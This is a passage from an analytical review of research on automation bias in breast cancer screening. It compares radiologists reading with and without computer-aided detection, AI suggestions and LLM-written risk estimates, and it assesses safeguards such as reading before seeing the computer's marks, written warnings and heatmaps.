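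This result warrants caution, partly because the radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the cancer rate in the rest of the data, those would include about 225 cancers. The radiologists missed roughly two dozen, so a few more misses would have noticeably narrowed the gap. Sites with CAD may also have had different patients, or radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult images.

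The gap also looks too big for missing marks alone to explain. In Taplin's experiment, radiologists found about 7 percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used CAD. If CAD left a quarter of all cancers unmarked, that loss would lower overall sensitivity by less than 2 points. Lehman and colleagues found a difference of 6.3 points. Missing marks could account for all of it only if CAD left almost nine in ten cancers unmarked, or if the effect in clinics were several times larger than in the experiment.

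Registry data can't establish whether a radiologist missed a cancer by deferring to the software, because registries record the radiologist's decision and whether the woman had cancer, but not where the software put its marks. To blame a miss on deference, researchers would need to know that the cancer was unmarked and that the same radiologist would have caught it alone. The evidence for false alarms is a little better, since recall rose at the facilities that adopted CAD in Fenton's studies, but something else could have changed there at the same time.

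The data show that CAD brought American screening little or no benefit, whatever the reason.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

In Europe, where two people usually read each mammogram, the practical question was whether CAD could replace one of them. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in the CADET II trial, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28, so for most of the women they could compare the results of both methods on the same mammogram.

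Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). Single readers using CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%, which is about five more per 1,000.

This looks much better for CAD than the American results do, but the comparison was different. The American studies compared readers who used CAD with readers who didn't. CADET II had no group of single readers working without CAD, so it didn't directly measure how much the software contributed to the single readers' success. In its introduction, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* cites studies in which a second reader raised cancer detection by 4% to 14%. On those figures, one unaided reader in the trial would have found between 175 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would account for the other 7 to 23. But the readers in the trial may have been unusually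 good.

The English and American results may also differ because CADET II usually tested each method on the same mammograms, which removes differences between patients that might have distorted the American results. The English readers also worked in a programme that already recalled far fewer women, and they may have been better at dismissing false marks. Still, CAD did not reduce false alarms in either the English or the American results.

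The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, but some of the cancers appear to have been different. The 227 appear to be those that at least one method found. If so, 170 were found by both methods, 29 only by double reading and 28 only by the single reader with CAD. With that many cancers found by only one method, the similar totals could be due to chance, and the trial could not rule out a true difference in sensitivity of about six percentage points in either direction. The sensitivity figures also leave out any cancer that both methods missed.

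Shortly before CADET II, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined the studies that had tested either approach in routine screening. Ten studies compared a single reader with and without CAD, and 17 compared two readers with one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means more cancers found or more women recalled than with a single unaided reader.

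| Added to a single reader | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader, with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |

The intervals for cancers found overlap almost completely, so these figures do not prove that a second reader finds more cancers than CAD does. The difference in recall is much clearer, although the individual studies varied a lot. Taylor and Potts saw "strong grounds" for preferring double reading with arbitration, but their full paper, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, concludes only that the evidence for it is stronger.

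### What a second reader supplies

Unlike CAD, a second reader gives a verdict on the whole mammogram. Taylor, who had led the original British trial, suspected that this difference partly explained why the software hadn't helped. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, the trial's summary by Taylor, Champness and colleagues, lists three possible causes: too many false marks, poor detection of subtle cancers, and the fact that marks "cannot serve as aids to decision-making".

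A second reader's objection is also far more likely to be right than a CAD mark. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which more than one in eight of the women whom only the second reader recalled had cancer. Lehman and colleagues used an optimistic estimate that at most one CAD mark in 2,000 reveals a cancer the reader would have missed.

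Two human readers in England disagree about roughly 35 women in every 1,000, few enough for a third person to review each case. Sending every computer mark that the reader dismissed to a third person would be impractical. In the sample of older mammograms that Gilbert and colleagues studied, the software marked 64% of healthy women's images, so a third person would have to review more than 600 women in every 1,000. In practice, the reader who dismissed a spot, or never noticed it, decides alone whether the computer was right to mark it.

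A computer could do more than this if it gave its own verdict on each woman, as newer AI systems do in some screening programmes.

### When the second reader can see the first one's decision

Two readers give separate judgments only if the second doesn't rely on the first. Screening programmes have not always ensured this. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study from the film era, reports that second readers tried not to look at the first reader's opinion before forming their own, because properly hiding it would have been too complex. European guidance used to recommend hiding the first reader's opinion, but the latest version recommends this only for research.

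English screening software has an option that hides the first reader's opinion and shows only the word "Entered". Some centres use it and others don't, so Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, could compare second readers who were blinded to the first opinion with those who weren't. Their data covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, and the second reader was blinded for about a third of them.

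When the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and unblinded ones in 33.0%. The first reader recalled 39,407 women in the unblinded group, so the difference amounts to about 2,200 fewer disagreements. If deference caused all of it, about 2,200 women missed a disagreement that could have sent them to arbitration, though some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had recalled.

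Seeing that the first reader had judged a woman normal made no such difference. Cooper and colleagues estimate that, among such women at their first screening, second readers recalled 2.33% when blinded to the first reader's decision and 2.32% when not. Second readers seem to have deferred to the first reader only when that reader recalled the woman. This may be because almost every woman is judged normal, so the second reader learns little from another normal result, while a recall is unusual and draws attention to a possible abnormality.

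The result was more false alarms, with no clear effect on missed cancers:

| After arbitration | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Women with a cancer found by screening | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Sensitivity, counting cancers in the next three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Deference doesn't explain all of the difference in recall. First readers decide before the second reader does, but they too recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Cooper and colleagues suggest that centres using blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients, or that first readers behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision. At the six centres that used both methods, blinding was also associated with fewer recalls, so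 differences between centres are a less convincing explanation for the whole effect.

An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found that unblinded second reading did more harm. Sensitivity was 83.1% when second readers were blinded and 75.5% when they were not. With blinding, fewer cancers appeared between screenings (1.5 per 1,000 women, compared with 2.1), but there were more false alarms. This suggests that some unblinded Dutch readers, unlike the English ones, accepted a colleague's judgement that a woman did not need recall. They may have been more reluctant to disagree because the Dutch programme recalled every woman about whom readers disagreed, whereas the English one sent disagreements to arbitration.

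The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to settle the original disagreements, to test the effect of arbitration. Sensitivity was still higher with blinding, at 76% compared with 72.7%, but arbitration lowered it in both groups because the third reader rejected some correct recalls. The disagreements preserved by blinding therefore did not always lead to the cancer being detected.

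## Wrong suggestions from current mammography AI

The computer aids in these trials only marked places for the reader to check. Current systems use deep learning, in which a program learns from many example images, and they also score how suspicious an area or a whole mammogram looks. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* notes that several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists. Readers therefore have better reason to follow current AI than the older software.

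### A simulated AI with 12 planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what radiologists do when the computer suggests the wrong BI-RADS category. BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, is a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 means a harmless finding, and 3 means a probably harmless finding that usually calls for another look within months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (very likely cancer) normally lead to a biopsy. Confusing a 3 with a 4 is therefore more likely to change the woman's care than confusing a 1 with a 2.

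Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and displayed them in a realistic interface. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

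| Radiologists | Average experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table refer to those 40, the very experienced group, with fifteen years of experience, was right on about 71%, barely better than copying, and the inexperienced group on about 62%. The less experienced groups did worse than copying because they also rejected about one correct suggestion in five.

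The 10 correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system credible. They also gave the radiologists a false idea of its accuracy, since software that is right 70% of the time would get its first 10 suggestions right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports that Dratsch and colleagues worry radiologists who come to trust an AI will "start mindlessly following" it. But the experiment can't show how much the 10 correct suggestions affected the results, because no other group saw errors from the beginning.

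The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point gap for the inexperienced group combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Choosing the exact category is hard even without AI. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) working alone matched the experts' category in only 46.6% of readings, though they were within one category in 88.6%. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about the same alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different mammograms and readers.

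### Cancers that a commercial system missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a real system and had unaided readings for comparison. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. The software scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10.

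The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The drop was much larger than the 7 points in Taplin's experiment with the older software.

Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on these cases with AI. They made 0.44 per second with it and 0.47 without, or about 13 instead of 14 in a 30-second reading. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But one fewer fixation seems too little to explain a 32-point drop. The fixation rate also can't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may have seen it and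 dismissed it because it had no mark, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested of their film readers.

Hall also reports that the readers' search changed only when the AI was wrong. If missing marks make people search less, they should have shortened the search for healthy women too, because the reader sees an unmarked image whether the software has missed a cancer or correctly cleared a healthy woman. But the study included only six healthy women whom the software had correctly cleared, so it could easily have failed to detect this effect.

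### Why false marks seemed to do less harm

Readers made fewer false alarms with AI than without it on the 14 healthy women whom the software had falsely flagged, although false marks might have been expected to cause more. Median specificity on these women rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers using AI still wrongly recalled about six in ten of them, so they weren't good at dismissing false marks.

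The software's low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried about a spot. AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with AI.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone. Their recall of the cancers that AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, and their recall of the falsely flagged healthy women fell from 79% to 61%. The odds of recall fell by a factor of about 3.8 for the cancers and about 2.4 for the healthy women. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain much of both drops, with the missing AI marks further reducing recall of the cancers.

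An earlier Swedish study with Lunit's software found the same pattern in a larger set of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. After discussion of the cases that either reader had flagged, sensitivity fell from 81% without AI to 75% with it, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times in the AI session and added one only 6 times. Most of the dropped suspicions were false, but 57 were in women with cancer.

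Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the AI pulled readers towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Its threshold for flagging a mammogram came from an earlier study, which chose it to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. On these mammograms the AI had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, and the readers' sensitivity and specificity both moved towards those figures. On this account, readers treat missing marks and low scores alike, and recall fewer women in response to either.

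The asymmetry may not hold for less experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents who saw a real system's output raised their BI-RADS category in 16% of the readings where the system reported medium or high suspicion, but lowered it in only 5% of the readings where the system found nothing.

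*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulges in the arteries of the brain, reports that false AI marks also swayed inexperienced readers. They rated 23% of scans as unremarkable when the AI had placed a false mark, compared with 63% when they read without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Taib's readers were nearly all experienced, and years of screening mostly healthy women may have taught them to dismiss suspicious spots.

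### How often real systems make these mistakes

In both main experiments the computer was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI on ordinary screening mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of examinations, depending on how high a score counted as suspicious. In Taib's set, the computer missed a cancer in 23% of examinations.

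That comparison makes the test set look more unrealistic than it was, because the low percentages mostly reflect how rare cancer is. In a Norwegian study that Zeng and colleagues included, the AI missed 212 of 957 cancers, or 22%, compared with 35% in Taib's set. The 957 include cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening, many of which were probably not visible on the images. The test set was artificial in how often readers met a cancer the AI had missed. If such cancers occur in 0.12% of examinations, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would come across about six.

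Readers also behave differently when a test set contains many cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their readers with the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The original radiologists had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The test readers, working without AI, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%, though nobody had told them how many of the women had cancer. Taib's unaided readers were probably also more suspicious than usual. If so, they caught some cancers that they would have passed as normal in a clinic, and part of the 32-point loss came from AI bringing their suspicion back to near its usual level.

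Familiarity with the AI could make the effect larger in practice. The readers in Taib's study had little experience with AI, but a clinic's readers may have watched it perform well for years. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. As Hall reports, she recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

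Another weakness is that every reader worked alone first and with AI second, so anything else that made them more cautious over the six weeks would look like an effect of the software. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order and software from the same company, so their agreement with Taib doesn't rule this out. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are also too few to give a precise estimate.

A different experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that second readers deferred less to AI than to people. The odds that they would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a human reader. The AI still wasn't the better first reader overall, because its lower specificity led to more errors.

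### How AI can mislead readers and still help on average

Other studies have found that readers do better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without an AI system called Transpara. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy woman. With Transpara, the average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

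Here, too, eye tracking showed that AI made readers search less of the image. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it, but they looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Searching less does no harm if the AI has marked the right place, but it becomes dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else.

Whether readers find more cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one. If it misses a share q of the cancers, then

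change in sensitivity = (1 − q) × gain on detected cancers − q × loss on missed cancers

In Taib's study, readers lost 32 points on the cancers the AI missed. With the same loss, if an AI misses one cancer in ten, readers break even by gaining about 3.6 points on the rest. In Taib's set, where the AI missed 14 of 40, they would need to gain about 17 points on the rest. A study that reports only the average can therefore show a benefit even when readers do much worse on the cancers the AI misses.

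The same is true of large trials. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The 6.4 already excludes any cancers that readers missed because they trusted the AI. If an AI missed 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the top of Zeng's range, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, readers would miss about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000. This estimate is probably too high, because trusting the AI makes no difference for cancers that readers would have missed anyway.

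In July 2026, a week after Taib's study came out in *Radiology*, the same journal published a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that AI raised the general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about the specialists' rate. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that the person using the AI, not the algorithm, explains the difference between the two results. A simpler explanation is that Taib's main result covers only cancers the AI had missed, while the other study covers everyone screened.

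More deference would sometimes be better. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, the AI alone did better than the readers who used it, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial. He concluded that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). But they could not have known this while reading, and the same advice would have been harmful for Taib's readers.

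Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers concentrate on missing fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not mean more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Achieving both would take a more accurate system, not just a different threshold. In the review by Zeng and colleagues, lowering the threshold enough to cut missed cancers from 0.12% to 0.02% of examinations raised false alarms from 11% to 72%. Readers would again be dismissing marks on most healthy women's images, as they did with the older software.

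Dratsch and colleagues propose showing readers how confident the AI is. Readers in Taib's study saw scores on the AI's marks, but these scores can't help readers find a cancer the AI didn't mark.

### Risk estimates from a language model

All of these systems analyse images. In October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested written estimates from a language model instead, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, to write 15 fictional cases, each with a patient history and a description of the images. Five cases were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Two radiologists checked each case and agreed on the right answer.

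Each case had two versions, both with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk" followed by a percentage and a short interpretation. The estimate fitted the case in one version and was deliberately wrong in the other, differing from the fitting estimate by a median of 41 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each received one version of every case. They assigned a BI-RADS category, recommended a next step and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate.

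Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

| Residents and task | Accuracy with a fitting estimate | Accuracy with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
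| Advanced, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents. The early-stage residents' accuracy on the next step fell most on malignant cases, from 92% with a fitting estimate to 48% with one that was too low. They were not fully convinced by the wrong estimates, since their median confidence in them was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the fitting ones. The advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for fitting estimates and 1 for wrong ones.

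This difference between experience levels is much bigger than the one Dratsch and colleagues found, perhaps because written findings made the wrong estimates easier to spot. Someone reading a mammogram has to find the abnormality first, but a case description already includes what is on the image and often how it looks, so an experienced resident can see that a 20% risk doesn't fit.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also argue that wrong estimates affected residents' decisions about the next step more than their choice of BI-RADS category. Accuracy did fall further for the next step, by 16.7 points compared with 10.7. But they support the argument by claiming that residents often chose the right category and the wrong next step, and rarely the reverse. This is inconsistent with their own totals. With wrong estimates, residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right category only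 93 times, so they must have chosen the right next step with the wrong category more often than the reverse.

Every case in the experiment came with an estimate, so, as in Dratsch's study, it is uncertain how much of each gap was harm from wrong estimates. The residents filled in the forms online without supervision and could have looked things up. A language model produced the text, but the estimates were fixed before any resident saw them, so the model could not adjust them to a resident's opinion.

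## Reading the mammogram before seeing the computer's answer

The most common advice for limiting automation bias is that reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the computer's. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for computer-aided mammography. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for a rule that makes people decide before they get advice. The hope is that someone who has already searched the whole image and committed to an answer will rely less on the computer's marks.

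### Marks shown at once, on request or after a first search

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared three ways of showing the computer's marks. Each of the two experiments had 20 participants from the University of Warwick's pool of paid volunteers. Their average age was about 19, and they had no training in reading mammograms, so they first practised on examples. Kunar made the test images by pasting pictures of four real cancers onto healthy mammograms.

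Each participant judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. Red boxes simulated the software's marks. Of the 100 images with cancer, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

Each experiment had two sessions. In one, the marks appeared together with the image. In the other, participants first answered without the marks. In the first experiment, they could then ask to see the marks and change their answer, while in the second they always saw the marks and answered again.

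| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | After a first answer, on request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | After a first answer, always | 21% | No significant difference |

When the marks were optional, participants asked for them on only 34% of images and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. As a result, they missed cancers that the marks would have shown them, but they also made fewer false alarms because they rarely saw the false marks. On the images where they did ask, they missed about as many cancers as when the marks appeared automatically, and false marks misled them more often, possibly because they asked about images they were already unsure of. There is no sign that making the marks optional made participants more independent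 when they did look.

Participants missed the fewest cancers when they answered first and were then always shown the computer's marks, and Kunar recommends this order for all clinical settings. The benefit came from cancers where the computer had marked the wrong place. For unmarked cancers, which Taib's readers and the British film readers often missed, answering first made no significant difference. For correctly marked cancers, it raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that some participants who had already answered "no cancer" stuck to that answer and dismissed a correct mark.

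Whether a first search helps overall therefore depends on how often the computer is wrong. In this experiment the marks failed on 40% of the cancers. The first search cost 5 percentage points on correctly marked cancers. On the others it must have gained between about 14.5 and 27.5 points, depending on whether the overall figures weight the three kinds of cancer equally or by number. If the computer fails to mark a share q of the cancers correctly, then

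change in misses = 5 × (1 − q) − gain × q

On these figures, a first search reduces misses only if q is above roughly 15% to 26%. The ImageChecker missed 6% of the screen-detected cancers in Gilbert and colleagues' sample, so these volunteers would probably have done better seeing its marks from the start. With the AI in the Norwegian study, which missed 22%, a first search might or might not reduce misses.

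Searching first also helped when the marks were wrongly placed, which is odd. Participants did not search more carefully the second time, since their second answer took about half a second and their first about 1.25 seconds. Kunar's explanation is that when a mark appeared after they had answered "no cancer", they assumed the software had found something they had missed and changed their answer. The new answer counted as correct even though the mark was on healthy tissue, because participants never had to show where the cancer was. If Kunar is right, part of the improvement came from deferring to a wrong mark.

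Participants scored no better overall with the first search on a measure of how well they could tell cancers from healthy images, which supports this reading. They had mainly become more willing to answer "cancer". That should also have produced more false alarms, and Kunar finds it puzzling that it didn't.

The experiments also differ greatly from clinical practice. Taib's readers spent a median of 25 seconds on an image with no marks, twenty times as long as these volunteers spent on a first answer. A radiologist searches the image much more fully before forming a first opinion, so the marks might be less likely to change it.

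Readers may also search less carefully the first time if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look when marks would follow than when none would. Kunar argues that the better detection in the second experiment counts against this concern. But neither experiment had a session without any marks, so they can't show whether the first search was as careful as an unaided one.

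### Warnings and written messages

Warning people that the computer makes mistakes would be an easier safeguard. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments, each with 40 volunteers, again from Warwick and without medical training. In each experiment, half the volunteers read a message about the benefits of the computer's marks and half read a warning.

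The first warning, that using the marks incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer, had no measurable effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave a much stronger warning, telling participants that the marks were often wrong and that they should ignore them. Compared with people told to use the marks, these participants made fewer false alarms on falsely marked images and missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place. They did just as well on correctly marked cancers, so they had evidently not ignored the marks completely.

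Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. In the third experiment, only a tenth did, and the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer significantly reduced misses. Cancers are far rarer than that in real screening, and missing one is more serious than raising a false alarm.

The effect of the strong warning may also look bigger than it was. The comparison group had read that the marks accurately predicted where the cancer was. Nobody received neutral instructions, so some of the difference between the groups could come from that encouragement instead of the warning.

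The mild warning is probably closer to what institutions give their staff and to the EU AI Act's aim that overseers remain aware of automation bias. The medical students in Lyell's study received a similar warning and still did worse with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

The Warwick researchers also tried replacing the boxes with text beside the image, in case the boxes themselves drew people's attention too strongly. In *The message matters*, 152 volunteers in four groups searched 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. Two groups saw a message ("Cancer Present" for one, "Cancer Likely" for the other) only for images that the simulated software judged suspicious. The other two groups saw the same messages, but also an all-clear ("Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely") for every other image. The software was right about two thirds of the images.

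Participants still relied on the computer too much. They missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the difference in how often they missed flagged and unflagged cancers was larger. An explicit all-clear seems to reassure people more than no warning does. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest missed the fewest cancers, without raising more false alarms.

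That comparison is between different people, and the group that saw only "Cancer Likely" missed more of the cancers marked with that message than of the unmarked ones, which the researchers couldn't explain. Still, the harm from an explicit all-clear is a reason to be cautious about systems that give a verdict on every case. Language models usually give one, because they answer whatever the user asks.

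### Ratings only where the reader asks

Another way to keep the reader's search independent is never to show all the marks. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes a workstation on which readers clicked on a spot that worried them. If the software had found something there, it outlined the area and rated how likely it was to be cancer; otherwise it gave no rating. The computer therefore helped readers judge only the spots they had chosen themselves. The researchers chose this design because they thought readers often see a cancer but misjudge it.

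Four screening radiologists and five other people who had learned to read mammograms tested the workstation. They read 120 Dutch screening mammograms with and without the software, a later version of the ImageChecker. Forty of the women had a cancer that the original screening had missed. The software had found 33 of these cancers, but had also picked out 546 areas that were not cancer.

The researchers measured how many cancers readers located at thresholds that would recall no more than 10% of healthy women. They also tried taking a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's rating for each spot the reader had reported, which gave the reader no chance to defer.

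| Readers | Reading alone | Using the software on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Readers did better with the software and took no longer over each case. Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with it. Three of the four radiologists did worse when they weighed the ratings themselves than when the formula did it. Four people are too few to prove much, and across all nine readers the difference between the formula and using the software on request was not statistically significant. But the result suggests that radiologists may get more from a computer's opinion when they are not the ones who combine it with their own.

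The drawback is that the software can't help with a cancer the reader never suspects. On average, each reader neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 areas where the software had correctly found a cancer. Ordinary marks would have pointed these out. A reader might also click on a real cancer, get no rating and feel reassured, the same omission error that missing marks cause. The experiment included only seven cancers that the software had not found, too few to measure this.

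Optional help may also go unused, as it did at Warwick. The nine readers checked about half of the areas the software had picked out, with radiologists checking fewer than the others. But the readers knew roughly how many of the women had cancer, so they had good reason to be suspicious. The experiment did not include ordinary marks for comparison. Kunar cites a later study by Hupse and colleagues that included them and found ratings on request more effective, but cancers were common in that study too, and readers saw some mammograms more than once.

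### Wrong advice before and after a first opinion

Filippo Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both orders on radiologists using current AI. For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Each radiologist read the set alone, then with the AI's recommended categories, which were similar to those of BI-RADS, and finally with the categories and a heatmap. The readings were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

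In AI-first cases, the researchers counted how often the radiologist followed a shifted recommendation. In AI-second cases, where radiologists could revise their first opinion, they counted how often the radiologist abandoned a correct one for the AI's wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results:

| Reading session | Followed wrong advice, AI-first | Changed to wrong advice, AI-second |
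|---|---|---|
| AI without heatmaps | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI with heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The denominators make sense if each order applied to half of the shifted cases. Thirty per cent of 200 mammograms is 60, so six radiologists would have made 360 readings, 180 in each order. The rates by experience also fit. The two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first cases (25 of 60) and changed to it in 38.3% of AI-second cases (23 of 60). For the two most experienced, the rates were 30.0% (18 of 60) and 28.3% (17 of 60).

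The AI-second rate was only four cases lower. Radiologists who had already recorded the correct answer still gave it up about a third of the time. Recording a first opinion therefore does little to protect the final one if the reader is free to revise it. A likely reason is that readers take the AI's disagreement as a sign that they have overlooked something. That is often a sensible conclusion, but here the AI's advice was wrong.

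The two rates measure slightly different things, and a fairer comparison might make the first opinion look worse. Radiologists could abandon a correct first opinion only in cases where they had formed one. On the unshifted cases, unaided readings were right 86.2% of the time. If first opinions on the shifted cases were equally good, about 155 of the 180 were correct, and radiologists abandoned 39% of them. The AI-first figure probably includes some cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without advice.

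The study was also small. Even if all the readings were independent, the true AI-second rate could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower than the AI-first rate to about 8 points higher. With only six radiologists, the real uncertainty is greater, so forming a first opinion may give moderate protection that this study could not detect. The study came from one hospital, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system should be.

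### Whether heatmaps help

The heatmaps, made with a technique called Grad-CAM, coloured the parts of the mammogram that had most influenced the AI's output. A radiologist could use one to check whether the AI had reacted to something that looked like cancer. With heatmaps, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often, whether they saw the AI's output before or after reading the mammogram. The least experienced improved most, with their rate of following wrong advice falling from 41.7% to 20.0% in AI-first cases. Even the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one shifted case in six.

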